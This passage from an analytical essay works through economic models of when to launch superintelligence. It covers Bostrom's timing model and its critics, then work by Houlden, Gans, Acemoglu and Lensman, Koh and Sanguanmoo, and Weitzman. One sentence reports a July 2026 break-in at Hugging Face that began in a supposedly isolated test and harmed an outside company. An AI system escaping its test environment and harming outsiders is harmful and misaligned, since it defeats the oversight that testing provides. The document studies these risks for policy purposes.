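| 5% | 33% | 8.2 years | 55% |
| 10% | 19% | 9.1 years | 64% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 3.8 years | 88% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 20 months | 95% |

(Because k is a continuous rate, it is slightly larger than the yearly fall. A fall of 10% a year means that k is 0.105.)

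The wait is shorter when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk but loses 1.25 points through deaths, so waiting is not worthwhile. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the first year removes five points for about the same loss. Later years remove less, and after nine years the gain and the loss are both about two points a year. If the risk falls by 90% a year, almost none is left after 20 months. The wait is longest, at 9.3 years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

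Damon Binder published a model with this structure in 2021, but he defined m as the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, which makes m much smaller. If m is 0.1% and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch when the risk reaches about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that takes 38 years instead of nine. People who care mainly about their own survival would therefore accept about 20 times as much risk as is best for humanity's survival.

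### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to be launched. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without some medical breakthrough. Unlike "Astronomical Waste", the paper considers only the interests of existing people. It also leaves out what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

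The first version allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

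(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

The second version adds the option of waiting and refines the launch rule by also counting the years before the launch. If m₀ is the death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after it, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). With Bostrom's inputs and a 10% yearly fall in risk, this threshold is 18.6%, versus 19.2% under the simpler rule. The next table gives some of the paper's results.

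| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4 in the top right corner. A reader who reprogrammed the model pointed out the mistake in the comments on the paper, and the paper's formula gives 31.4.

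### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes how the model values years of life. The waits below come from the paper and assume that the risk falls by 10% a year. The now-or-never cutoffs follow from the paper's formulas.

| Version | Now-or-never cutoff | Wait from 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
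| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3%, life after launch twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 3%, life after launch ten times as good | 94% | None | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 3%, twice as good, with risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The 97% cutoff depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth only 33 years at full weight, and 40 years are worth 18. The cutoff therefore falls to 44%, and the waits become longer because there is less to gain from launching.

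If life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting can instead favor an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike putting off the improvement. But even an infinitely good life after the launch would not justify accepting every level of risk. At a 3% discount rate, with the risk falling by 10% a year, waiting is still better if the risk is above 34%, because it improves the chance of ever having that life.

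Bostrom models risk aversion with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, but applies it to years of life instead of consumption. This is mild risk aversion, since someone with that curvature would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double the discounted value of the rest of their life. Someone who would accept only a 10% chance for the same gain has a curvature of about 0.85, which lowers the now-or-never cutoff from 61% to about 18%. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results, but he tests no curvature above 0.35 with this utility function.

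Launching on the best date can still be very dangerous. In the version of the model with risk aversion, if the risk starts at 50% or more and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%. If the risk falls by 50% a year, that chance is about 4%.

### Who wants an early launch

People with less time left have more to lose by waiting. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Under the launch rule, someone with 10 years left should want to wait about three months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait 12 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

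A prioritarian policymaker gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would all benefit from one. The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. Some people believe that a person who has lived 70 years has already had a full life. If so, the young have the stronger claim, and the best launch date is later.

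Bostrom rejects that view, partly because old people often do. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives for it. Bostrom acknowledges that concern for grandchildren is a reason to wait, but replies that young people's concern for their parents and grandparents may roughly cancel it out.

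### Pausing after the capability exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have built a system that counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly that it can do any intellectual work a person can. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. The paper therefore divides the time after that point, but before wide deployment, into four phases. In the first scenario, risk falls at a rate of

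- 70% a year for about the first four months (0.3 years),
- 25% a year for the next year,
- 5% a year for the following five years, and
- 2% a year after that.

A system that starts with a 20% risk would be down to 14% after four months and 10% after 1.3 years. The next five years would lower it only to 8%, so most of the benefit comes early.

The next table shows the best length for a pause once AGI is ready, assuming that safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until that point. The starting risk is the risk of launching today.

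| Years until AGI is ready | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 4 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1 month | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

This is the basis for the paper's main conclusion, that a short pause after developers reach the capability is often best. But many of the pauses in the table last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which is when the assumed phases end. If the period of rapid progress lasted three years instead of one, many of the pauses would be longer. The model gives a good reason to pause while research is going unusually well, but it doesn't forecast how long that will last.

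If developers can also speed up the work before AGI, the model often recommends doing so. Suppose AGI would normally take five years and launching today would carry a 20% risk. The best plan is then to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This recommendation assumes that researchers would make the same rapid progress during the pause despite having five fewer years to prepare, and that developers would be able to pause when competition might be most intense.

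The best pause also depends on the death rate before launch. Suppose AGI is ready now and the launch risk is 50%. If medical advances cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year before the launch, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. At a starting risk of 20%, if the death rate doubles because early systems make the world more dangerous, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to about seven months. Bostrom considers a sudden rise in deaths more likely than a sudden fall, because new treatments take years to test and distribute.

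### Testing during the pause

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its risk when AGI becomes available is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment.

Suppose again that AGI is ready now. By the first test, about two months later, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date.

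Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the first scenario, it raises the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress in the third phase, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing raises expected utility in all eight of the paper's scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%. Bostrom says these gains are small partly because he assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Tests are useless if developers will launch regardless of the results.

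### How much depends on the 1,400 years

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that the life expectancy of 1,400 years seemed arbitrary, and that using a million years would make the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom replied that the number was "picked somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that the later models do not favor an immediate launch in all those cases, even with a lifespan of a billion years.

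The paper's timing formula shows that the reader was right to question the number but wrong about which direction matters. The next table applies the formula to other lifespans, assuming no discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Life expectancy after launch | Now-or-never cutoff | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 20% | 3.8% | 16 years | 24 years |
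| 60 years | 33% | 6.4% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 15% | 2.5 years | 11 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1 million years | Over 99.99% | 19.2% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

Raising life expectancy after a successful launch from 1,400 years to a million barely changes the wait, because 1,400 years is already far more than people would otherwise have. Lowering it to 50 or 60 years makes the wait much longer. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect US life expectancy in 2100 to be only ten years higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, which is closest to the top row. Unequal access would also lengthen the wait. If only 1% of people received the treatments that extend life to 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 54 years and the now-or-never cutoff would be 25%.

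The assumed death rate before the launch is also questionable. An average of 40 remaining years implies a death rate of 2.5% a year only if people are equally likely to die at every age, but most deaths come late in life. The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model therefore overstates the number of people who would die during a short delay by a factor of about three.

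Under the launch rule, with a death rate of 0.75% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, deployment should wait until the risk is below 7%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes ten years instead of a few months. Ten years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But the case for a very short wait is still clearly weaker than the paper's tables suggest.

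### Objections to counting only existing people's years

Another reader noticed that a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of people who die. The simple model would then also favor killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% could live slightly more than 1,400 years, which most people would find horrifying.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. The model leaves out how the benefits are distributed and how much people dislike risk, so the paper goes on to more complex versions. He added that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem. For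 example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing formula is when the risk has fallen to 32%.

The reader's point is a strong objection to using life expectancy alone. Like Jones's models, the timing formula gives extinction no more weight than the same expected number of separate deaths, so anyone who also wants humanity to survive should choose a lower cutoff.

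Many critics also object that the model leaves out future people. Oliver Habryka argued in the same discussion that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and would probably have driven humanity extinct. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the model's perspective the whole of ethics, and that it helps to work out what each plausible view implies before combining them. He also noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

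Even a little concern for future people changes the results considerably. One reader recalculated the waits on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Starting from a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, which is still enormous, while the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. Every wait in the paper's first timing table grows by at least four years. (Where the risk never falls, of course, the sacrifice achieves nothing.)

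Existing people also care about more than how long they live. Jan Kulveit pointed out that they want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed, and said AI might help them understand the world better. He left their wish that the world not end for a future analysis of existential risk. This omits a preference that could easily outweigh the others, because a failed launch threatens it most directly.

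In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the paper does not address consent, and argues that nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. If he is right, a planner who launches at a 20% risk for their benefit overrides their wishes.

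If safety research keeps lowering the risk, each generation that runs the model again will start from a lower risk and find that a shorter wait is needed. The threshold for launching stays the same if the other inputs stay the same, so society eventually reaches it. This answers the last objection in the discussion, in which a reader worried that each generation would postpone the launch again and it would never happen.

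### What the paper recommends

Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the launch date, and a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, move development to less careful companies or countries, or turn into a permanent ban. It might also let computing power accumulate, so that progress is dangerously fast when development resumes.

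The paper finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But the paper estimates that the leader is currently only a few months ahead. Governments could impose longer pauses, but these could go wrong in more ways.

Haggstrom fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice anyway, and accuses Bostrom of making a bold claim that he can disown when challenged. The paper's disclaimer is clear, but the practical upshot it offers, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", includes a policy of moving quickly toward AGI. The recommendation to pause late is better supported than the recommendation to hurry beforehand, because it depends only on researchers learning more from a finished system than from its predecessors.

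### Pausing when AI also raises growth

Bostrom's model values longer and better lives but leaves out economic growth, which Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model includes. In Jones's model, society chooses how many years to run a risky AI that makes people richer. Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year while the AI is off, and lets society pause before turning it on so that researchers can make it safer.

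Houlden first considers a six-month pause for an AI that raises growth to 30% and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In the original results, the pause improves welfare only when the curvature of utility is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts risk by the larger amount. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future. In the other cases, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the benefit of lower risk.

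Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if the risk keeps falling while society waits. In the original table, a pause is best only if the risk falls fast enough and either the curvature or the discount rate is low. According to a correction in August 2025, the code had searched only near its starting point and missed better pause lengths further away. With the corrected code, a pause is also best in additional cases.

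One recalculation assumes a curvature of 2, a discount rate of 2% and a yearly extinction risk that starts at 1% and falls by about 10% a year while deployment is paused. If society turns the AI on immediately, the best plan is to run it for about two and a half years, which raises expected welfare by 1.2% compared with never using it. The gain rises to 1.3% after a six-month pause and to 2.2% after a 15-year pause, when society can run the AI for about seven years. High curvature can therefore favor a long pause, because richer people gain less from growth and have more reason to wait for a safer system.

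### When faster progress lowers the total risk

A delay can also increase the total risk to humanity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress may make an eventual catastrophe less likely because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes rich sooner. Richer people will give up more consumption for safety, so the yearly risk may first rise and then fall as technology advances.

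The first reason applies to state risk. Suppose society spends 20 years at a dangerous level of technology, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. The total probability of catastrophe is then 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, society spends only 10 years there and the probability falls to 4.9%.

With step risk, if society must make ten advances and each carries a hazard of 0.01, the total risk is again 9.5%, but making the advances faster does not lower it. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, illustrated this with Bostrom's comparison of inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. The urn may contain a black ball that destroys civilization, and drawing faster does not change the chance that the next ball is black.

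Moving faster may also make each advance more dangerous. If making the ten advances twice as fast doubles the risk of each one, the total probability of catastrophe rises from 9.5% to 18%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in *Strategy* (2026), explain that the safest growth rate may then be finite, but it is above zero if there is any state risk. If society stopped at a dangerous level of technology, the state risk would continue indefinitely and a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

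The safest speed depends on which risk is larger. Let v be the speed of progress compared with today, S the total state hazard at today's speed and B the total step hazard. If state risk falls in proportion to speed and step risk rises in proportion to it, the total hazard is

S/v + Bv,

which is smallest when v = √(S/B). If S is 0.10 and B is 0.025, progress should be twice as fast as today. If the two numbers are the other way round, it should be half as fast.

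Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster progress raises consumption and lowers total risk, so there is no trade-off between consumption and safety. They allow that sufficiently extreme policy failures, or a large enough direct effect of speed on risk, could reverse the result.

Their argument for acceleration concerns progress that speeds up all sectors equally. If a policy speeds up AI capabilities but not safety research, dangerous systems could arrive before people know how to control them. A participant in the same online discussion cited an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, that extra computing power and larger teams help people build unsafe AI more than safe AI. If so, even speeding up both equally could increase the risk. Delaying only the most dangerous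 AI systems could reduce step risk while medicine, safety research and the rest of the economy continued to advance.

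## Deciding while the risk is uncertain

The calculations so far have treated the effect of a safety measure as known, even when the figure was a guess. But a government may have little idea whether a testing program works. It can act on its average estimate, wait until it knows more, or use a decision rule that doesn't depend on probabilities.

### When the program may not work

The six-month testing program costs $9.1 trillion, including the cost of delay. Suppose it has a 30% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which is worth $34 trillion, and a 70% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is then $10.2 trillion, which is $1.1 trillion more than its cost. The program breaks even if its chance of working is 9.1/34, or about 27%.

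| $ trillion | Program works (30%) | Program does nothing (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain from adopting | +24.9 | −9.1 | +1.1 |
| Net gain from rejecting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret from adopting | 0 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Regret from rejecting | 24.9 | 0 | 7.5 |

The value of information is the gain in expected value from learning something before deciding. If the government could find out for certain whether the program works, it would adopt the program only if it does. There is a 30% chance that it works, which would gain $24.9 trillion, so the expected gain is $7.5 trillion. Without that information, the government's best choice has an expected gain of $1.1 trillion, so perfect information is worth about $6.4 trillion.

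Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a pilot study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the program works. A favorable result raises the chance that the program works from 30% to 63%, so the government should adopt it. An unfavorable result lowers the chance to 10%, so the government should reject it. Following the pilot's results gains $4.7 trillion on average, so the pilot is worth $3.6 trillion. If the pilot delayed AI at a cost of $49 billion a day, it would still be worth running for up to about 73 days. If researchers could run it while developers were still building the new systems, it would cost almost nothing.

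As with Bostrom's safety tests, information has no value if it cannot change the decision. A pilot whose result is correct only 53% of the time has no value here, because even an unfavorable result would leave the chance of success at 27.5%, slightly above the break-even point.

### Choosing by regret

In the table, adopting has a lower expected regret than rejecting, $6.4 trillion against $7.5 trillion. As in the opening example, expected regret ranks the options in the same order as expected value does, because

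expected regret of an option = average result with perfect foresight − expected value of the option.

The first term is the same for every option. The expected regret of the best option is also equal to the value of perfect information, $6.4 trillion in this case. (The opening example had higher regrets because foresight there included knowing whether a catastrophe would happen. Here it includes only knowing whether the program works.)

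The minimax regret rule ignores the probabilities and picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The worst regret from adopting is $9.1 trillion and the worst from rejecting is $24.9 trillion, so the rule favors adopting. But it would still favor adopting if the program had only a 1% chance of working, when adopting would lose $8.8 trillion in expectation. Minimax regret and expected value lead to different choices whenever the chance of success is below 27%.

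Expected value and minimax regret can also lead to different program sizes. Suppose the government can buy any fraction of the program, with costs and benefits in proportion. Maximizing expected value means buying all of it if the chance of success is above 27% and none of it if the chance is below 27%. Minimax regret means buying 73%, which limits the worst regret to $6.7 trillion whether the program succeeds or fails. This hedge appeals to people who have no idea what the chance of success is, but it ignores useful information when someone has even a rough estimate.

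### Learning as time passes

A government that lets AI spread through the economy makes a series of decisions and may learn something between them. If it cannot undo its early choices, it has a reason to keep its options open. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses this reasoning to argue that a risky new technology is best adopted gradually. It also concludes that faster growth from the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

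In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of turning out to have very harmful uses. If it does, a disaster arrives at a rate λ per year. Each sector using the new technology at that point has a probability η of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers damage forever. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming.

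Let O be a sector's output with the old technology, N its output with the new one, and d the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of N. The two technologies improve at rates g_O and g_N, and the discount rate is ρ. If both technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should adopt the new one when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain. The bracket is the present value of what society loses if the disaster traps the sector, and μλη is the yearly chance that the sector is trapped this way.

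Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of harm at 20% and the average wait for a disaster, if there is one, at 20 years. They assume that half of the sectors cannot switch back, damage ranges from one to five times output, the discount rate is 4%, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. The next table applies the rule to a sector where damage would be twice output, after 30 years without a disaster, when the probability of harm has fallen to 5.3%. Values are in years of the old technology's output.

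| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain this year from adopting | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Loss if a disaster traps the sector | 136 | 908 |
| Expected loss this year | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Should the sector adopt? | Yes | No |

Faster improvement raises the immediate gain nearly fourfold, but it raises the possible loss almost sevenfold. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and its present value is very large when the growth rate is close to the discount rate. A short delay then also matters little compared with the value of the whole future. Full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one, although by the same formula the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one.

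The result depends on damage being large and permanent. If damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner. The assumption that nobody ever learns to repair the damage is also strong over centuries, and much of the loss in the table comes from the distant future.

Companies in this model adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each sector. A government with less information could bar the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until a certain date and leave the others free to choose. If the companies that would cause the most harm to society would suffer little of it themselves, a single tax on all sectors cannot replace such a ban, because those companies would still adopt first.

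### Learning from use

In that model, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the new technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning from actual use.

Gans's model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b in each period and may also cause damage d, which is larger than b. The government chooses how much of the economy uses AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the second period equals the share of the economy that used it, so full use is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

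Suppose first that the government can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Let μ again be the probability of harm and β the weight of the second period relative to the first. Adopting AI everywhere gains b − μd on average in the first period. In the second, it gains b if AI is safe and nothing otherwise, because the government withdraws it. The total is positive if

μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

(The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus sign.) If AI brings a benefit of 1 and might do damage of 4, and β is 0.9, adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% probability of harm. Without learning, the limit would be 25%. Between 25% and 39%, the government expects to lose in the first period, but what it learns is worth more than the loss.

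If the government cannot withdraw AI, widespread use becomes more dangerous. The next table shows first-period adoption, calculated from the payoffs in Gans's model with the same numbers. The last column assumes that laboratory research would detect a harmful system half the time.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
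|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | None |
| 27% | None | 100% | 45% | None |
| 35% | None | 100% | None | None |

In the last column, the government should adopt AI everywhere in the second period if the laboratory finds no harm. With the same benefits, damage and beliefs, the best policy ranges from immediate use everywhere to no use, depending only on how people learn and whether they can reverse course. When use is irreversible but also the only way to learn, an optimist should slow down and a mild pessimist should try the technology on a limited scale.

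Gans expects laboratory learning to work best when laboratory conditions match those outside, as they often do for drugs and building materials. It works less well when harm depends on how people respond. A school that tries an AI tool for a month may see students lose motivation, but miss better ways of learning that take years to develop. A short test of a social media algorithm could instead understate the harm, because some of it appears only once everyone uses the algorithm.

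The case for learning from use fails when the risk is extinction, because nobody learns from a catastrophe that kills everyone. In Gans's model, the government survives the first period and uses what it learned in the second. Use can still reveal lesser failures that bear on how likely a catastrophe is, so its value depends on whether these warnings come before the catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was such a warning. It also shows that the two kinds of learning overlap, because it began in a supposedly isolated test and harmed an outside company.

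The choice between releasing a system early and waiting can depend on the type of harm. Bad advice from chatbots and many kinds of fraud appear mainly once a system is in use, and the company can then correct or withdraw it, which favors early release with close monitoring. A model that can help people make biological weapons favors waiting for test results, because experts can test for much of that ability beforehand and nobody can recall every copy once the developer publishes the model.

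### A speed limit for both kinds of learning

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. The technology is either good or harmful. The company knows at least as much about it as the regulator does, but is more willing to gamble because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain.

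The regulator first works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It makes that path the company's upper limit and revises the limit as it learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee across everything the company might privately know and every motive of this kind it might have.

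An example shows why a limit is enough. Suppose each unit of the technology brings society a gain of 1 if it is good and a loss of 4 if it is harmful, while the company gains or loses 1. Society should want another unit only if the probability of harm is below 20%, but the company will want one if that probability is below 50%. The regulator estimates the probability of harm at 15% and allows one more unit.

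If the company's private tests raise its estimate above 50%, it will stop voluntarily, and society is better off. If they raise it only to 30%, the company will go ahead when society would prefer it to stop. But the regulator's 15% is already an average over everything the company might have found, including such cases, so on average society does at least as well as if the regulator had scaled up the technology itself. A tax could improve on this if the regulator knew the company's motives, but could make things worse if the regulator misjudged them.

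Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, of the policies with this guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would always want to keep following. If the regulator might later abandon its policy, a company may push ahead or hold back in the hope of getting easier rules.

The guarantee does not cover errors in the estimated probability that the technology is harmful. The company and the regulator start with the same estimate, and the regulator uses it to calculate the limit. If the regulator believes 15% when the evidence justifies 40%, it will set the limit too high. The model also has only one company, which always obeys the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where to set the limit.

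The three models can be compared by their assumptions.

| | How society learns | Can it reverse adoption? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology | Only in some sectors | Adopt gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors |
| Gans | People use the technology, or researchers study it in a laboratory | Yes in one version, no in the other | Adopt sooner if learning requires use, especially if adoption is reversible |
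| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both time and use | No | Limit how fast the technology can scale up, and revise the limit with new evidence |

All three models still rely on expected value, which requires someone to supply an initial probability of harm. Critics doubt that anyone can do this, or that the expected value is meaningful when the worst outcomes are so extreme.

### When the expected loss has no limit

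An expected loss can be infinite. Suppose consumption has a 1% chance of falling to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance of falling to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance of falling to a thousandth, and so on. If the curvature of utility is 2, each outcome is ten times as bad as the one before and a tenth as likely. Each therefore adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. The total would be finite if each outcome were a hundredth as likely as the one before.

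Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that the first case may be hard to rule out. People have to use limited data to infer how widely outcomes can vary, and the data contain little evidence about extreme disasters because these are rare. After allowing for this uncertainty, the chance of a disaster shrinks slowly as its size increases, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. In Weitzman's model, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of having a little more to consume in the future becomes infinite. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

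People die before consumption reaches zero, so Weitzman puts a floor under it, which makes the expected value finite. He ties the floor to the value of a statistical life. With a curvature of 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if survival is worth 100 times yearly consumption, and about 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times. The expected value can still be huge, and it depends on the value of survival, which nobody knows well. Weitzman suggests that this value is presumably much higher for a whole civilization than for one person.

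Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, along with a second set of historical data. The probability of a fall declined quickly enough with its size that, in a simplified version of the model, the theorem would require a curvature of at least 4. Most of the models in the earlier sections use values between 1 and 3.

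That history is weak evidence about AI, because wars and revolutions have ruined individual countries while the rest of the world kept trading and sending aid. Historical data also can't include a disaster that nobody survived to record.

Nordhaus's other objection also applies to AI. Weitzman's theorem concerns the size of the expected loss but includes no policy for reducing it, which is the same gap Parson found in Posner's asteroid calculation.

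Most of the models in the earlier sections also avoid infinite losses because death is their worst outcome and has a finite cost. In the six-month example, the loss cannot exceed $3,400 trillion, however many routes to extinction the analyst adds. But Weitzman's warning about sensitivity still applies, because if the true loss were ten times as large, the break-even risk reduction would fall from 0.27 to 0.027 percentage points. An analyst who thinks some outcomes are much worse than extinction would have to add them separately, and they could dominate the result.

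Nordhaus describes a way to check whether an analysis depends on very unlikely events. A city planning for earthquakes could first consider those with at least a 1% yearly chance, then lower the threshold to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance between buildings and the fault stops changing, the planners can ignore more remote events. If it keeps growing, the analysis has no stable answer. An analyst of AI can do the same by adding ever less likely and more harmful outcomes and checking whether the recommended policy keeps changing.

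### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A remote possibility can outweigh everything else even in a finite calculation. Nordhaus imagines that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, people should pay this however small the chance of a strike. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic, because societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

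A limit on the loss solves the problem in this case. If extinction costs $3,400 trillion, spending $10 trillion to prevent it is worthwhile only if that lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 340.

The problem returns if the analyst counts an enormous number of future people. At the exchange rate in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", a six-month delay needs to cut existential risk by only about 1 in 2 billion to be worthwhile. Nobody could test whether a program achieves a reduction that small, yet a policymaker who followed the calculation might give up trillions of dollars for it.

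Defenders of expected value can reply that such small effects may either raise or lower the risk. A delay could also raise it by 1 in 2 billion, for example by leaving people without a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic. Without evidence about which effect is larger, the calculation gives no reason to favor the delay. Another reply is to cap how much value the future can have, so that no promise of a vast benefit can outweigh everything else. But beyond some point, the planner would then see almost no difference between saving a billion future lives and saving a trillion.

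Neither reply justifies dismissing AI risk in general. The published estimates in earlier sections mostly run from a fraction of a percent to tens of percent, and the six-month program needed a risk reduction of 1 in 370. People routinely insure against risks of that size. The objection is strongest against proposals that look good only when an unmeasurable probability is multiplied by an astronomical number of lives.

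### Planning for the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, which requires no probabilities. Legal scholar Matthew Tokson recommends it for AI. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and that policymakers should not wait until they can measure that risk precisely.

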